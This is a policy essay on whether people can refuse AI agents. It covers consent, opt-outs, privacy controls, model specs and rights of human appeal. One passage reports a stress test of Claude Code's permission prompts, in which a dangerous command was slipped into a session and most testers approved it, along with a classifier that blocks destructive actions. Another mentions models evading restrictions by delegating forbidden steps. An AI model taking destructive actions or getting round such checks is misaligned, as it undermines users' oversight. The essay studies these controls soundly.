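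Companies could tell us more, because some have made it easier to refuse AI while keeping the product much the same. ChatGPT users who opted out of training in 2023 lost their saved chat history, but about a year later they could keep it. If opt-outs then rose sharply, the loss of history had been putting people off. Microsoft knows how many Australians switched to the plan without Copilot after it emailed them about refunds. Meta has been able to count the Europeans who choose less personalised ads since that choice became free in January 2026. None of the three companies seems to have published a comparison that would show how much these changes affected people's choices.

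The invented letting company, which receives 20,000 applications a year, could run an experiment by randomly assigning 2,000 applicants to each of four groups. The first group would deal only with the AI agent. The second could choose an employee for free, and the third could choose one for $8, roughly what the employee's time costs. The difference between the second and third groups would show how many people give up a human decision because of the price. The fourth group would have the same free choice as the second, but with a named employee and a promised date for the answer. If more people in the fourth group than in the second asked for an employee, some of those who accepted the AI agent in the second group were resigned to it, not indifferent. Groups of this size would be large enough to detect a difference of three percentage points.

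### Can consent do the job?

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, think that consent can't protect people from AI, however well companies ask for it. The two researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they see three obstacles:

- People can't foresee what they are agreeing to. A voice actor who records an audiobook can't anticipate everything a model might later say in that voice.
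- People can't really withdraw. Once a company has trained a model on someone's data, removing its influence may mean retraining the model.
- People may lose control by agreeing. A borrower who shares a financial history helps to build a system that may later refuse loans to that same borrower.

They add that constant requests wear people out until they agree to anything, which is also a worry about agents that keep asking for approval. They propose moving the burden from users to companies, through defaults that protect privacy and regulators who make companies prove they comply.

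The problem with withdrawal, which Carissa Véliz also described, doesn't stop people from refusing future training. Nobody can predict everything a model will do with their messages, but people can refuse without knowing that. The borrower's problem is older than AI, since banks were already refusing loans based on credit histories. Pistilli and Trevelin praise Apple's health apps, which ask people what data they want to share, with whom and for what. So they seem to accept that consent can work when the request is narrow and the person can see what it covers.

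Others want to repair consent through design. Utz and colleagues recommend notices with boxes that start empty, so that people tick only what they want to allow. Nouwens and colleagues suggest legally binding browser settings, so that people answer once instead of on every site. Both ideas would make refusing almost effortless and would probably cut acceptance drastically. Nouwens and colleagues describe heavy lobbying by the advertising industry against binding browser settings, which the expected drop in acceptance helps to explain.

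Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony's AI research arm, agree with Pistilli and Trevelin that a single yes or no to training is inadequate. They propose checking consent each time someone uses the model. A singer could allow songs in her style for teaching but not for advertising, and software would compare each request with her conditions before the model produced anything. Sony owns a large music business, which would gain from such a system. The system could suit famous singers, because users ask for them by name. It wouldn't help a tenant whose messages trained an AI letting agent, since no later request would mention her.

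In *The No-Reading Problem* (2014), Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz propose a warning box for contract terms. A company would survey its customers to learn what terms they expect. It could enforce a term worse than they expect only if it put that term in a standard box, with the most important terms at the top. This fits the evidence better than a longer or more prominent contract, because it gives people a few lines to read instead of thousands of words. The letting company would have to use the box to warn applicants that they could never speak to a person.

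In a city with some staffed buildings, a few applicants would then go elsewhere, and the company might reconsider. The box would have much less effect where every landlord uses an AI agent, because applicants who read the warning would have nowhere else to go. After a few years they would also come to expect the agent, and the company could then remove the term from the box.

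## Why are AI agents harder to refuse than other software?

A company can only warn people about what it can predict. The invented letting company could put "you will never speak to a person" in a warning box, but it couldn't list the emails its agent will read, because that depends on what each applicant's mailbox contains. Ordinary software such as a browser or a map does much the same thing for everybody, so Chinese regulators could list the data that 39 types of app need. An AI agent takes requests in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes, so it is hard to say beforehand what data it needs or what a person could withhold and still get the job done.

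### Tasks without fixed data needs

A request in ordinary language does not clearly limit the data needed to fulfil it. "Find me a flat near work" plainly requires the office address and a price limit. It might also require the user's salary, their partner's working hours and whether they have a child starting school. A human letting agent would ask for these details, but an AI agent with access to the user's calendar and messages can look them up, and each would probably improve the answer. The EU's Court of Justice separates useful data from indispensable data, but that line is hard to draw when the purpose of the service is to give better answers.

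An agent also needs access before anyone knows which data the task requires. To find three payslips in a mailbox, it has to search the mailbox. Kochar and colleagues cite one possible remedy, a design called AirGapAgent, in which a separate program passes on only the data relevant to the task, though somebody still has to tell that program what counts as relevant.

Data that an agent reads for one step can affect the next. If the letting company's agent comes across a hospital letter while looking for payslips, the letter may still be in its working memory when it assesses the application.

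An AI agent can also pass the user's data to other systems. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, a user asks one agent to book a trip. That agent reads the user's calendar and hands the booking to a second AI agent, which sends the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent and a booking system. The user has dealt only with the first agent and may never learn about the others.

Web browsers let people refuse in one place. Someone can turn on Global Privacy Control, a signal that asks websites not to sell or share the user's data, and the browser sends it with every request. California will require all browsers to include it from 2027. Agents have no equivalent. Most companies connect their agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and some connect agents to each other through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), but neither has a field for privacy preferences. Researchers who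 tried to send a user's preferences through these protocols had to put them in a general-purpose field. Even then, if one agent in the chain fails to pass them on, later agents can't act on them.

### The user's task or the company's purpose

Kochar and colleagues would judge whether a data use is necessary by the user's task, not the company's purpose. By requesting a task, the user accepts the data use it requires. For any other use, the company would need informed consent and would have to prove that the user understood the important terms.

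Suppose someone asks an agent to book a weekend in Lisbon. If the company's purpose is "improving travel services", it needs to keep the search history. If the purpose is only to book the trip, the company would have to delete the history afterward, unless the user wanted to keep it or a law required the company to.

European contract law could arrive at a similar rule. The Court of Justice asks what a company needs to deliver the main subject matter of its contract. That subject matter is easy to identify when the contract is for delivering a parcel, but a general-purpose agent's contract is to do whatever the user asks, so a company could argue that it needs access to everything the user might ever ask about. A judge could instead apply the test to each request separately, as the Court already requires for separable services, and the result would be close to a task-based rule.

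The weakness of a task-based rule is that people give agents broad tasks. If someone tells an agent to "look after my email", access to every message becomes necessary for the task, with no end date. A company that wanted more data could encourage such requests, for example with a button that lets the agent handle everything. The company would no longer define the service, but it would still have a lot of influence over what counts as the task.

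Like the GDPR, the rule limits only what data the agent may use, so it doesn't help a tenant who wants a person to answer the phone.

### What 30 AI products let people refuse

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited the AI products of large technology companies, the most valuable AI companies and the makers of two other popular chatbots. They read the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation for 30 products from 18 companies and found 788 controls, meaning settings or actions that stop or limit something. Of these, 567 fitted the researchers' five categories of preference:

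- Presence is whether the AI may be in the user's software at all, and whether it may run in the background.
- Collection is what data the agent may gather, including things users don't knowingly submit, such as the text they delete before sending a message.
- Secondary use covers advertising, analytics and training, as well as sharing with other agents and review by the company's staff.
- Persistence is whether the agent may stay after finishing its task, start new activity by itself or spread to other applications.
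- Autonomy is which decisions the agent may make without asking.

Most of the other controls dealt with things like marketing emails or deleting old data. The table shows how many products had at least one documented control of each type. The totals differ because some controls don't apply to every product.

| Category | What the user can refuse or limit | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The AI feature itself | 18 of 22 |
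| Presence | Proactive suggestions and background AI | 8 of 24 |
| Collection | Storage of what they submit | 19 of 30 |
| Collection | Usage and diagnostic data | 12 of 29 |
| Secondary use | Training AI models | 18 of 29 |
| Secondary use | Sale or sharing of data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Secondary use | Analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Secondary use | Human review | 6 of 30 |
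| Persistence | The agent's continued access | 11 of 28 |
| Persistence | Scheduled and background tasks | 14 of 25 |
| Autonomy | Actions without the user's approval | 19 of 28 |

Users can often refuse the AI feature itself, but few products let them refuse analytics or human review. Human review here means that employees or contractors read people's conversations, not that a person hears an appeal against an automated decision. Both are also among the uses of data that a task needs least, since a chatbot can answer a question whether or not a contractor reads it later.

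Users often can't tell whether they need to refuse anything, because the companies documented the default for only 40% of the controls, and for 19% of those that require a request to the company. Some controls also do less than their names suggest. Anthropic's Claude keeps "incognito" chats for 30 days, Google's Gemini keeps "temporary" ones for 72 hours, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, keeps "incognito" threads for 24 hours.

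Companies also reserve exceptions to the controls. Kochar and colleagues identify three: legal duties, security, and data that users submit. OpenAI may keep deleted chats beyond its usual 30 days if the law requires it. Google keeps all prompts and outputs from its Gemini service for businesses for 55 days to look for abuse. Gemini users who have turned off stored activity still give Google the last 24 hours of their chats if they submit feedback.

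Legal duties are at least outside the company's control. In May 2025, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because of a lawsuit those users weren't part of. The security exception is harder to limit, because the company decides what might be abuse and, in Google's case, keeps everybody's prompts to find it. The feedback exception is the hardest to justify. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that under the policies of the time, clicking a thumbs up or down could let OpenAI train on the whole conversation even if the user had opted out. Anthropic could keep such conversations for up to ten years. Few people would expect rating an answer to override a privacy setting.

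The audit probably overstates how much people can refuse. The researchers read what companies documented and didn't test whether the controls work. They counted a product if it had even one control, however well hidden. But they may have missed controls that companies offer only outside the United States or describe only to logged-in customers.

### The same answer with less data

Kochar and colleagues built eight small agent systems, ran each with and without privacy preferences, and compared what the user received. The result was the same in four of the eight. This comparison suggests a practical way to test necessity.

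One agent, a medical assistant, answered a question about blood pressure. Another planned a trip to Japan. By default, it read the user's past interactions, saved the itinerary to a profile and kept a log, but it produced the same itinerary without doing any of this. A third helped someone write to their manager about a raise. By default, it recorded that the writer had deleted a sentence about treatment costs and paused for 42 seconds over the salary figure. With recording off, the writer got the same email.

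The fourth handled eight ordinary searches on subjects such as the side effects of a diabetes drug, food benefits and signs of anxiety. From these, the system built a profile of the user's health, finances, housing, mental health and employment. With preferences set, it returned the same search results and kept no profile, but it still made the inferences before discarding them. The preferences therefore did not prevent the system from guessing at the user's mental health, which some users may object to even if the guess is never stored.

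A regulator could run this comparison on a commercial agent by giving it the same hundred tasks with a secondary use turned on and then off. It could then ask the company to explain any use that made no difference to the results. The company's description of its service would matter much less than it does now.

But the secondary uses may be harder to separate in a commercial product than in the researchers' prototypes. The comparison also leaves out benefits that come later or go to other people, such as a better repairs agent next year. Leaving them out seems right for a tenant who asked for a repair and not for a better model, but a company would dispute it.

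The prototypes also showed that the user's preferences couldn't control some uses of their data. In one prototype, an agent researched a phone on the websites of eight technology publishers. Publishers that honoured the user's refusal stopped logging the visits, but the agent provider's own log barely changed. It still recorded which publishers the agent had contacted, in what order and with what questions. If the provider also recorded that the user had refused tracking, the refusal would become tracked data too.

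People can check whether a company has honoured their refusal by looking for stored data if the agent runs on their own computer, but they have to trust the company if the agent runs on the company's servers and buys something overnight.

### Approving one action at a time

People can also refuse an agent's individual actions. In the weekend-trip prototype, four of the six actions went ahead without the traveller's approval under the platform's default settings. When the researchers applied the traveller's own preferences, the agent had to ask before doing anything they hadn't allowed, and it declined the action if nobody answered. The researchers didn't test how long real travellers would keep reading the questions, and they worry that the questions could become like cookie banners.

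Evidence from coding agents supports that worry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, but the rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so real developers, who have more to lose, might do better.

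Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point stopped answering some or all permission requests, either by turning off the checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for the type of command that can do almost anything on a computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the main alternative was a sandbox, which isolates the agent from anything it could damage but takes a lot of work to maintain.

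Anthropic replaced the approval requests with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had faced. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. Users can switch back, and those who had already chosen a different default keep it.

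Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between them. Even so, that interest is unlikely to explain all of the very large gap between 13.6% and 89%.

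But a classifier that blocks dangerous actions may not block unwanted ones. An agent that reorganises somebody's files or moves their dentist's appointment does nothing dangerous or irreversible, but the person may still object. Auto mode checks whether actions fit the user's intent, but it has to infer that intent from what the user has said. This is why Kochar and colleagues consider Claude Code's new default a weaker control than the one they recommend, even though it catches more dangerous commands than people do.

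Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections are presumably requests for changes, but they suggest that people will refuse when asked once about what they want done. An agent could ask once about the whole plan and again before any step that can't be undone. Kochar and colleagues propose something similar, with tiers based on how sensitive, serious or reversible an action is.

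### What AI developers promise users

Claude Code users can at least change their settings. When a business uses an agent to serve its customers, it usually controls the settings, and the customers may have no account with the company that developed the model. Those customers depend partly on the limits the developer sets for businesses.

OpenAI sets such limits in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Developers here are the businesses that build products on the model, such as the letting company.

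If a company instructs its agent never to pass tenants to an employee, that instruction generally overrides a tenant's request for a person. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI justified giving developers wide latitude by trusting that those who impose "overly restrictive rules" on users will be less competitive. That is plausible for a shopping chatbot but much less so for a landlord. OpenAI also applied some commitments, such as being open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, only to its own consumer products. It encouraged other businesses to follow them and pointed out that users could always turn to OpenAI's own products, but ChatGPT can't send a tenant a contractor to fix the boiler.

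Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found this order of authority essentially unchanged. Some of the additions should help users of agents. Models must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step, which matters when data passes along a chain of agents. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, gives the example that ChatGPT, when asked to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, shouldn't mention a pregnancy the user revealed in another conversation.

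Another change gives users less protection, at least on paper. OpenAI's rule that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions used to be at the highest level, which nobody can override. OpenAI moved it to a level that users can override. Under the 2025 wording, developers could override rules at that level too. If that is still true, a business could tell its agent to be less careful about side effects.

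The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but their behaviour can fall short of it. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance in OpenAI's tests, which is respectable for default behaviour but too low to guarantee that a model will follow the spec.

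Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, which relies more on character than on rules, as Mowshowitz observes, but the version published in January 2026 includes a few protections that a business can't remove. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The first protection helps only users who have another service to turn to, and a rule like the second would have helped Laura Mack, the tenant in Raleigh, only if she had thought to ask.

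### Somebody else's agent

People also meet agents that other people have chosen, but the controls in the audit belong to the agent's user. Mireshghallah and Li sort the ways AI exposes personal data into five types, and in three of them the victim can be a bystander. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a comment on a web page. Websites sometimes use such details to verify the identity of people who have forgotten their passwords. The cat's owner had no setting to turn off and may never find out that anyone searched.

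A more common problem is that if you write to a friend whose agent reads their mailbox, the agent reads your message too. In July 2025, Google gave Gemini access to phone, message and WhatsApp data, whether or not users had turned off its activity setting. Users could at least look for settings to change, but the people who had sent them messages had none.

A task-based rule makes this worse for the sender. If your friend asks an agent to summarise the week's messages, it needs to read your messages too. The rule protects users from the company, but it also lets those users authorise the use of other people's data. In Europe, your friend is probably exempt from the GDPR as a private individual. The company that provides the agent isn't exempt, so you might be able to object to what it does with your messages. You would first have to find out which company it was, and the company would have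 to find your messages in somebody else's mailbox.

The rule also works badly when a business uses the agent. An employer might ask its agent to find the ten best candidates among 3,000 applicants. If the employer counts as the user, it sets the task, and screening every applicant is necessary for that task. The applicants are then in the position Derek Mobley described in his lawsuit against Workday, and a definition of necessity intended to take power away from companies gives it back to the employer.

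People can refuse some agents informally by hanging up on an automated call, blocking a sender, or asking a friend not to let an agent read their messages. This only works if they know an agent is involved and can do without the person or organization using it. Kochar and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whom an agent in a chain is acting for, and someone who receives an unexpected email from an agent has the same difficulty.

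A tenant who hates dealing with the landlord's AI agent could use their own agent to deal with it. That might get the boiler fixed with less annoyance, but it would also give the tenant's messages to a second company, and it wouldn't help a tenant who objects to AI itself.

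## Is a right to appeal to a human as good as a right to refuse?

A tenant can't change the settings of a landlord's AI agent, and few laws let the tenant refuse to deal with the agent. Lawmakers more often provide for a person to review the decision afterwards. *The right to human decision* distinguishes three rights: to appeal a machine's decision to a human, to opt out and have a human decide from the start, and to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. Governments as different as China, Canada and Uruguay have endorsed some version of a right to a human decision.

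A right to appeal to a human helps people whom a machine has misjudged, as long as they appeal in time and the reviewer actually reconsiders the case. It doesn't help people who didn't want a machine to judge them in the first place.

### Why lawmakers prefer appeal

A company that offers an opt-out has to run a second process alongside its software, with staff who can decide cases from scratch. If it offers an appeal, the software still decides every case, and staff see only the disputed ones. An appeal also saves regulators work, because they don't have to determine whether the AI is necessary. California's agency dropped its necessity test once businesses could offer an appeal instead of an opt-out.

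An appeal also directs human effort at mistakes. An audit can show that screening software is accurate on average, but the rejected applicant may be the only one who knows that the unpaid debt belongs to somebody with the same name. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to general rules on AI systems. They model this right on due process, the principle that a government must hear people fairly before it takes something from them.

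Offering appeals instead of a right to refuse may save less staff time than it seems to. The invented letting company rejects about 19,000 of its 20,000 applicants a year. If 11.5% of them appealed, the appeal rate for treatment refusals by one group of American health insurers, and each appeal took ten minutes, staff would spend about 360 hours on appeals. If one applicant in ten opted out instead, staff would spend about 330 hours on their applications. Appeals take much less staff time only if far fewer people appeal than would have refused. That's probably true of flats, since most rejected applicants just try the next one, but then the time is saved largely because people don't appeal.

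### What an appeal can't put right

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, the ethicists who defended a patient's right to refuse AI diagnosis, have also proposed a kind of appeal. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2022), they argue that patients should be able to get a second opinion, which need not come from a physician. A second AI system could help a patient who fears a mistake, since a system built by different people might catch it, but it would not help a patient who wants a doctor to make the diagnosis.

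Holm (2024), in *AI threat to autonomy*, lists contesting a decision, getting a second opinion and receiving "human only" care as separate rights. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* reports that Ploug and other researchers have since called for patients to have a right to give or withdraw consent and a right to a second opinion.

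People who appeal also have to give reasons that a reviewer accepts. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) agrees with Ploug and Holm that patients may refuse AI, but objects to basing the right on a rational interest, because somebody would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. An appeal has the same drawback, since not wanting a machine to decide isn't a ground for changing the decision. A person with a right to refuse would need no further reason.

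A right to appeal doesn't help people who never receive a decision. *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the Biden White House published in 2022, describes an unemployment system in Colorado that required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. People without one couldn't get far enough in the process to be rejected.

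An appeal can also come too late. The Blueprint cites fraud-detection software that wrongly flagged unemployment claims. People then had their wages withheld and their tax refunds seized without a chance to explain. A successful appeal might return the money, but it wouldn't undo an eviction for rent they missed in the meantime.

In *AllotNet* (2026), a design for distributing humanitarian aid, the software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own", because some mistakes lead to a wasted trip while others deprive a person of aid. This rule protects people who would never have appealed. It is weaker where there isn't enough to go round. For example, a letting agent that puts an applicant 200th in the queue for one flat has in effect rejected them.

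### What the main rules offer

When a company relies on a contract or explicit consent to automate an important decision, Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the person have a human intervene, state their own view and contest the result. Under the regulators' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But the law doesn't explain how people should contest a decision, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) repeats Kaminski and Urban's complaint that the right is "barely articulated".

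European law has given people more help with explanations. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people can now demand an account of how their data led to a result that is good enough for them to check and contest the result. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some important decisions, including those that a human makes using the AI's output. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* argues that an explanation alone doesn't satisfy the right to contest. This seems right, because a company can explain a decision perfectly and still refuse to reconsider it.

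The American Blueprint proposed both a right to refuse and a right to appeal. People would be able to opt out in favour of a human "where appropriate" without being penalised, and to turn to a person if the system failed or they disagreed with it. In urgent cases, the human review should if possible come before any harm. The Blueprint was not binding, but in March 2024 the White House's budget office, OMB, turned much of it into rules for federal agencies.

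OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies to offer both an appeal and an opt-out, where practicable, for AI that significantly affected people's rights. It didn't require an opt-out from AI used only against fraud or cyberattacks or in criminal investigations. An agency could also waive the opt-out if it showed that a human alternative would be less fair or that the opt-out would cause the agency undue hardship. California's 2023 draft had similar exceptions.

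Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024, and the Trump administration replaced the rules in April 2025. OMB's new version keeps "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", but it lets people opt out only in pilot programmes, and only "when possible". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses how much of the old approach survived. That is fair for testing and human review, but the general right to refuse ended after only about four months in force.

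Spain's Law 10/2025, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025), bans companies from using answering machines or similar tools as their only customer service. Customers who call or write online can ask for a person at any point, and companies must connect 95% of these requests, on average, within three minutes. A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor. A company generally can't cut off a continuing service until it has answered a customer's complaint about the reason. The company has to prove that it complied.

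The law covers essential services such as energy, water and transport, as well as other large companies, though banks and phone companies follow their own sector's rules first. According to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide from a certification company, businesses have until 28 December 2026 to comply, so it's too early to know whether companies will meet the three-minute target. From June 2026, an EU directive also requires member countries to give people who buy financial services online a right to human intervention when the seller uses a chatbot.

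Spain's law would help a tenant who wants to talk to someone about the boiler more than data protection or contract law would. If the letting company owned its flats, it would probably be large enough for the law to cover it. A rejected applicant would gain less, since the law mostly protects people who already have a contract or a personalised offer. The law also doesn't stop the company from letting the AI decide which repairs to make, and the human operator may just read out what the AI decided.

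| Rule or proposal | Human appeal or review | Refusing the AI and keeping the service |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Yes, for important automated decisions based on a contract or consent | Not if the decision is necessary for the contract |
| US Blueprint, 2022 (not binding) | Yes, before the harm if possible | Yes, "where appropriate" |
| US federal agencies, 2024 rules | Yes, where practicable | Yes, where practicable, with exceptions for fraud, fairness and hardship |
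| US federal agencies, 2025 rules | Yes, "when appropriate" | Only in pilot programmes, "when possible" |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | A person on request, then a supervisor | For conversations with customer service, but not for decisions |
| Ploug and Holm's proposals for patients | A second opinion, not necessarily from a doctor | Yes |

### Few people appeal

The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that 33 million Americans, most of them over 65, use instead of the government's Medicare programme. These insurers require doctors to get approval before some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Only 11.5% of those denials led to an appeal, and insurers wholly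 or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

Appeals corrected about 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged. We can't assume that four-fifths of the unchallenged denials were wrong too, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some denials also reflected missing paperwork. But if only one in five of the unchallenged denials would have been overturned, that would be almost twice as many as appeals corrected.

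The figures include all denials, whether or not AI was involved. They may make appeals against AI look better than they are, because a patient often has a doctor who knows the system and can file the appeal, while a rejected tenant usually has nobody to help. The preamble to Spain's law notes that older people, poorer people and those in small towns tend to have weaker digital skills, which also makes an online appeal harder for them.

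Kaiser's members and doctors appealed against 1.6% of its denials, while CVS Health's appealed against 19.9%. Centene denied 12.3% of requests and reversed 95.5% of contested denials. An insurer in that position saves money on every unchallenged denial, so it has little financial reason to improve its first decisions. In the government's own programme, where far fewer treatments need approval, only 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022. Since January 2026, the government has been testing AI and other technology for such approvals in six states, which could eventually produce better evidence on AI.

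There is less evidence on how many people use opt-outs. Airport face scanners should be a good test, because passengers at American security checkpoints can decline the scan and have an officer check their ID without missing their flight. The Blueprint called for organisations to publish statistics on who chooses the human alternative, but such figures remain scarce. A low opt-out rate wouldn't prove that passengers are happy with the scan, because some may expect trouble if they decline. Many people in the cookie survey by Utz and colleagues expected the same, and passengers with a plane to catch have more reason to worry.

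### Does the reviewer really look again?

An appeal to a human is useful only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendation 70% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often judges deferred to the tool, because they may have reached the same decision without it. Several recent studies found that people often overrode such recommendations.

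In a laboratory study covered by the same review, participants changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases, which suggests that people stick to their own initial judgement. In an appeal, the reviewer usually sees the machine's answer before forming a view, so if people rarely depart from their starting point, the reviewer may keep the machine's answer.

It also matters which decisions people change. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. An appeal needs reviewers to step in more often in those cases. The paid testers similarly let through most of the dangerous commands from Anthropic's coding agent, though they were approving a long series of requests, while someone handling an appeal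 at least knows that the decision is disputed.

Even a reviewer who spots the mistake may be afraid to correct it. The Blueprint describes a patient who couldn't get pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her records with her dog's. Even after she found out what had gone wrong, her doctors were afraid to override the system.

Careful review takes time. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals at an e-commerce company. The 19 that succeeded took an average of 4.89 investigative steps, against 2.00 for the rest. The sample is tiny, and difficult cases may need more steps, but a company that allowed time for only two steps would probably uphold more of its own decisions. The study's purpose was to have language models learn from human reviewers how to judge appeals. If companies adopt such systems, an appeal against an AI's decision may be judged by another AI.

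Nevada planned to use AI to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). The AI would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and draft a recommendation. A human referee who agreed would just sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it also makes disagreeing more trouble than agreeing.

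A company could make reviewers less likely to defer to the machine by hiding its decision until they have reached their own. Few companies are likely to do this voluntarily, because it takes as long as deciding the case from scratch. With an opt-out, the employee has no machine decision to defer to.

### The case against a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that people shouldn't have a general right to a human decision. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes mainly about governments, and first argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than humans on tasks both can do. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and stopped using software that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer.

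Evidence on appeals gives Huq some support. *Man and machine* cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but their own judgement made their predictions worse, on average, than the algorithm's alone.

Huq also considers whether people have an interest in taking part in decisions about them, whatever the result. He doubts that this interest can justify the right, partly because the law often lets someone else, such as a lawyer, take part on our behalf. Some people may even prefer a machine. A person claiming welfare might feel less ashamed answering a program's questions than a clerk's.

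Finally, Huq doubts that an individual right would do much to restrain powerful organisations. The people who hold it are scattered and open to pressure from governments and companies, and the right doesn't change that imbalance of power. The Medicare figures support this, since patients left most denials unchallenged. He would prefer regular audits and a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a system that uses sound data and meets proper standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports his view and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

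Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that pointing out human flaws doesn't show that machines are better, because decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms handle badly. Huq partly agrees, since in 2020 he thought machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. That view is harder to defend now that AI systems can read a tenant's letter about a divorce and a missed payment and respond to what it says. If they do this well, people will need a human less to correct errors, but those who want a person to judge them will still object.

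Another problem is that even a well-calibrated system will get some individual cases wrong. Huq himself describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee looked into it and found the mistake. An audit might lead to better software the next year, but Taylor needed housing at the time.

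Huq's argument about accuracy is strongest against replacing an accurate system for everyone. In Flint, the city's decision harmed families with lead pipes, whether or not they had wanted it. But a person who opts out individually bears most of the risk of a worse decision. If a job applicant knows the software is more accurate and still wants a manager to read the application, it's hard to see why accuracy should settle the matter.

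Opting out can still affect others. People will tend to choose a human when they expect to do better with one, so an applicant with a bad payment record and a lot of charm has a reason to refuse the software. The landlord may then lose money, and a less charming applicant may lose the flat. The landlord can limit this by having the employee ask for the same documents and apply the same income rule as the software. A human would still make the decision, but applicants would gain little by choosing the judge they expected to be more lenient.

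## What would a real power to refuse require, and what would it cost?

Applicants may try to game a right to refuse AI, but companies can do so more easily. A company can grant the right and then make it worthless by charging people to use it, leaving them on hold, or defining the AI as part of the service. People would have a real power to refuse only if the law prevented all three.

### Seven conditions

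A law that gave people a veto would need at least these rules:

1. The core service is what the user asked for, whatever the provider calls it.
2. People can refuse each use of AI separately.
3. People who refuse get an alternative of similar quality at a similar price.
4. The provider doesn't penalise them in other ways.
5. People can refuse later as well as at sign-up.
6. The provider has to prove that it complies, and that it needs any AI it won't let people refuse.
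7. Somebody other than the individual user can enforce the rules.

No law contains all seven, but each has some precedent.

If the user's request defines the service, the letting company can't make its agent necessary by advertising "AI-managed letting". The proposal by Kochar and colleagues to judge necessity by the user's task comes closest, but when a landlord or employer runs the agent, necessity should depend on what the person dealing with the agent has asked for. An applicant has asked the landlord to consider them for a flat, which the landlord can do without software. Similarly, an employer's wish to rank 3,000 candidates in a morning wouldn't make its agent necessary.

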